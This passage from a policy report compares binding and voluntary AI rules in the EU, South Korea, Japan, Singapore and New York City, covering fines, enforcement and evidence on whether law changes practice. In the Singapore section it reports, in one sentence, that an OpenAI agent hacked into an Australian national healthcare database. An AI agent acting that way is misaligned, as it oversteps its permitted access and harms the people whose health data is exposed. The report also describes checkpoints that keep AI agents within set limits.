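The fine for breaking the high-risk rules is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks at most €120,000.

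The chance of paying a fine matters as much as its size. Suppose a company with a turnover of €500 million, for which both limits come to €15 million, would have to spend €300,000 a year to oversee its hiring software properly. If it has a 1% chance each year of getting caught and paying the maximum, the expected fine is €150,000, and it saves money by breaking the rule. At 5%, the expected fine is €750,000. Real fines will usually be below the maximum, since authorities must consider, for example, the harm done and how far the company cooperated. Inspections would have to be more frequent to have the same effect.

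A public body might not face a fine, because each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities. This would apply to the hypothetical welfare office whose decisions nobody can contest. Its claimants could demand an explanation of the software's role in a refusal, but that wouldn't reverse the decision.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider could launch hiring software for private employers in November 2027 and avoid the oversight requirements as long as it did not change the design significantly, which would give it a reason not to make improvements.

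Most AI systems fall outside the high-risk category. For these systems, the Act has officials encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover issues such as harm to vulnerable people. A companion chatbot in the EU must tell users that it is an AI and must not manipulate them in ways the Act bans. Beyond that, its effect on their loneliness is largely left to voluntary rules, as in Singapore.

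### South Korea and Japan: law with small fines or none

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. A company that offers such a system must have people manage and supervise it. The company must also have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as that is technically possible, measures to protect users, and documents showing what it did.

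The science ministry enforces these duties. It can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that neglects human oversight can be fined only if it ignores such an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

A US$20,000 fine costs a large company less than employing one reviewer for a year. The order is the more serious threat because it can require a change to the design itself. For example, officials can tell a lender to put a person back into its loan decisions. The order's effect depends on how often the ministry investigates, and the law is too new to have a useful record.

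Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly intended to encourage AI research and use, and it contains no fines. The law requires the government to draw up guidelines, and the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its ten elements that December to meet this requirement. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the guidelines are voluntary. If improper use of AI has harmed someone's rights, the government can look into the case and offer guidance or advice.

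Suppose a Japanese gambling app exploits impulses the player is unaware of, contrary to the ministries' guidelines for business. Officials could investigate and advise the company to stop. If it refused, they would need another law, such as one on gambling or consumer protection, to force it to. This approach depends on companies caring about their reputation with the government and the public. Many large Japanese firms do, but a small overseas developer with no reputation to protect could ignore the guidelines.

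### Singapore: pressure from the regulator a firm already has

Singapore has no general AI law, but its voluntary principles are gaining force in finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. Boards and senior managers have to oversee the risks, with clear accountability, and decide how much risk the firm will accept.

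The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over the AI lifecycle in October 2028. The later stage is more likely to alter a product. Firms can draw on a handbook with case studies that MAS published in March 2026, written with a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms.

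MAS guidelines are not law, and a breach does not by itself lead to a fine. But MAS considers how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's overall risk, and a bank depends on MAS for its licence. This gives MAS much more leverage than PDPC has when it publishes a voluntary framework. Firms can tailor their approach to their risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026), so a bank may still choose its own thresholds, but MAS can ask for its reasons.

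The guidelines also affect developers that MAS does not supervise. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for AI in its services even when an outside company develops or runs it. A bank that buys scoring software therefore has good reason to ask for test results and an override before it signs the contract. A supplier that sells to several banks might find it simplest to include both in its standard product.

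In a July 2026 white paper, MAS and the industry propose checkpoints that verify and record each action an AI agent is about to take, so that it stays within set limits. A payment tool that refuses refunds above S$50 applies the same idea. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), firms have tested the checkpoints in areas such as payments and wealth management. They are still only a proposal, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

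The accreditation scheme that began naming testing firms on 14 October 2026 certifies testers rather than products. AsiaOne lists the first five as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation's programme examines their technical, operational and financial fitness, and accreditation lasts a year. Each firm is accredited for particular kinds of test, so a firm good at attacking chatbots may not be accredited to test agents.

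This should help a company that wants a competent tester. But nobody has to hire one, and a company that gets a bad report can keep it to itself. The scheme would have more force if a regulator or a large buyer accepted only reports from accredited firms.

Ministers have hinted at going further. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports the position of Josephine Teo, the digital minister, on 6 October. The questions in Parliament came after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. The next day, a senior minister of state said that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*, 2026). He also said that sector regulators already work with operators of critical services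 on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not".

None of this commits Singapore to passing a statute. The most likely next step is probably more of what MAS has done, in sectors that already have a strong regulator. That would do little for people who use a companion app or apply for a job at a firm that no regulator supervises.

### Evidence that law changes practice

Much of the evidence comes from privacy, where binding rules are oldest. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, including four surveys that compared how practitioners rank different concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers link to privacy regulation. Practitioners gave fairness and transparency fairly high priority in two of the surveys, but ranked them below concerns such as safety and reliability in the other two.

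This pattern is consistent with law focusing attention, but there are other explanations. Privacy is an older concern than fairness in AI, customers understand it, and a data leak is embarrassing even without a fine. A ranking also doesn't show what anyone built. In the early studies, practitioners who raised privacy because of the law were usually thinking of software in general, not AI.

Practitioners also cite the law when they ask for resources, and this works best in firms that already have a legal or compliance department. The AI Act was useful in this way even before its high-risk rules applied, and one group of researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists to design an impact assessment form that matches it. Postponing those rules may have weakened the argument, since a manager can now reply that there is plenty of time.

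Customers can have a similar effect. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. This pressure comes from reputation and ordinary demand, and it protects paying customers but not people like rejected job applicants, who don't pay for the system.

Existing binding rules in finance, healthcare and human resources changed companies' policies more than their products. Companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or experts to do it, so the testing remained improvised.

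*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. No voluntary principle has a measured effect close to this size. But these estimates concern which products exist, not how they are designed, and the apps that disappeared may have been careless with people's data, useful to them, or both.

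### New York's missing audits

New York City has had a binding rule on hiring software since 2023, which makes it one of the few places where researchers can measure the results. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool. Fines can reach US$1,500 per violation.

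For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing report means that the employer has no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is breaking the law.

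Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even full compliance might have changed few products, because the law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an audit showing that its software selects 50 men for every 30 women and keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. pymetrics would have had to adjust the model to meet its four-fifths threshold. These results are strong evidence that a legal duty to publish is not enough when companies decide whether it covers them and hardly anyone checks. They are much weaker evidence about a law that requires a working override and provides for inspectors to test it.

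### Paperwork, lost products and speed

The amount of paperwork a rule produces seems to depend more on what it requires than on whether it is binding. All but five of the 112 checks in AI Verify, which is voluntary, require documents. China's rule that a companion chatbot must stop when told to is binding, and a tester can check it without reading any policies. Opponents of binding rules still argue that they produce documents instead of better systems, and practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed fear that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. However, the reviewers attribute much of this to a shortage of money and staff, which affects voluntary work too.

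The other main objection is that binding rules deter useful products, and the app study supports it. The study estimates that consumers lost a good deal from the apps that developers never went on to make, though the estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. The same could happen with AI. If the cost of compliance led a small company to abandon software that spots exploited workers, regulators would not see the harm to the workers who went without help. Lower fines for small companies reduce this risk only partly, since a start-up still has to pay for the assessment and the records.

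Voluntary rules are also supposed to adapt faster, though binding rules can be quick too. IMDA revised its framework for agents within four months, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the last of its high-risk rules will start in 2028. China, however, drafted binding rules on companion chatbots and brought them into force in under seven months. Those rules cover one kind of product, and China's government faces far fewer obstacles than the EU, which needs the agreement of a parliament and 27 member states. A democracy might not want to legislate in the same way, but it could copy the narrow scope.

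The weakness of voluntary rules is harder to fix. Only careful companies adopt them, so they do least for the people who most need protection. A careful company may even lose business by adopting them. If a responsible lender gives up its midnight offers, and the 6% of extra business they bring, a rival can still send its own. A binding rule would stop both lenders, so the responsible one might welcome it.

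Better evidence should be available from 2028. The Commission has to publish its first review of the AI Act by 2 August that year, only eight months after the rules for hiring and credit software begin. A full assessment of enforcement is due by August 2031. Without waiting for these reports, researchers could test whether reviewers can override similar hiring software that one company sells in both Germany and Singapore. A difference between the two versions would suggest that the law had an effect. If both had the override, the result would be harder to interpret, because the company might have built one product for the strictest market and sold it everywhere.
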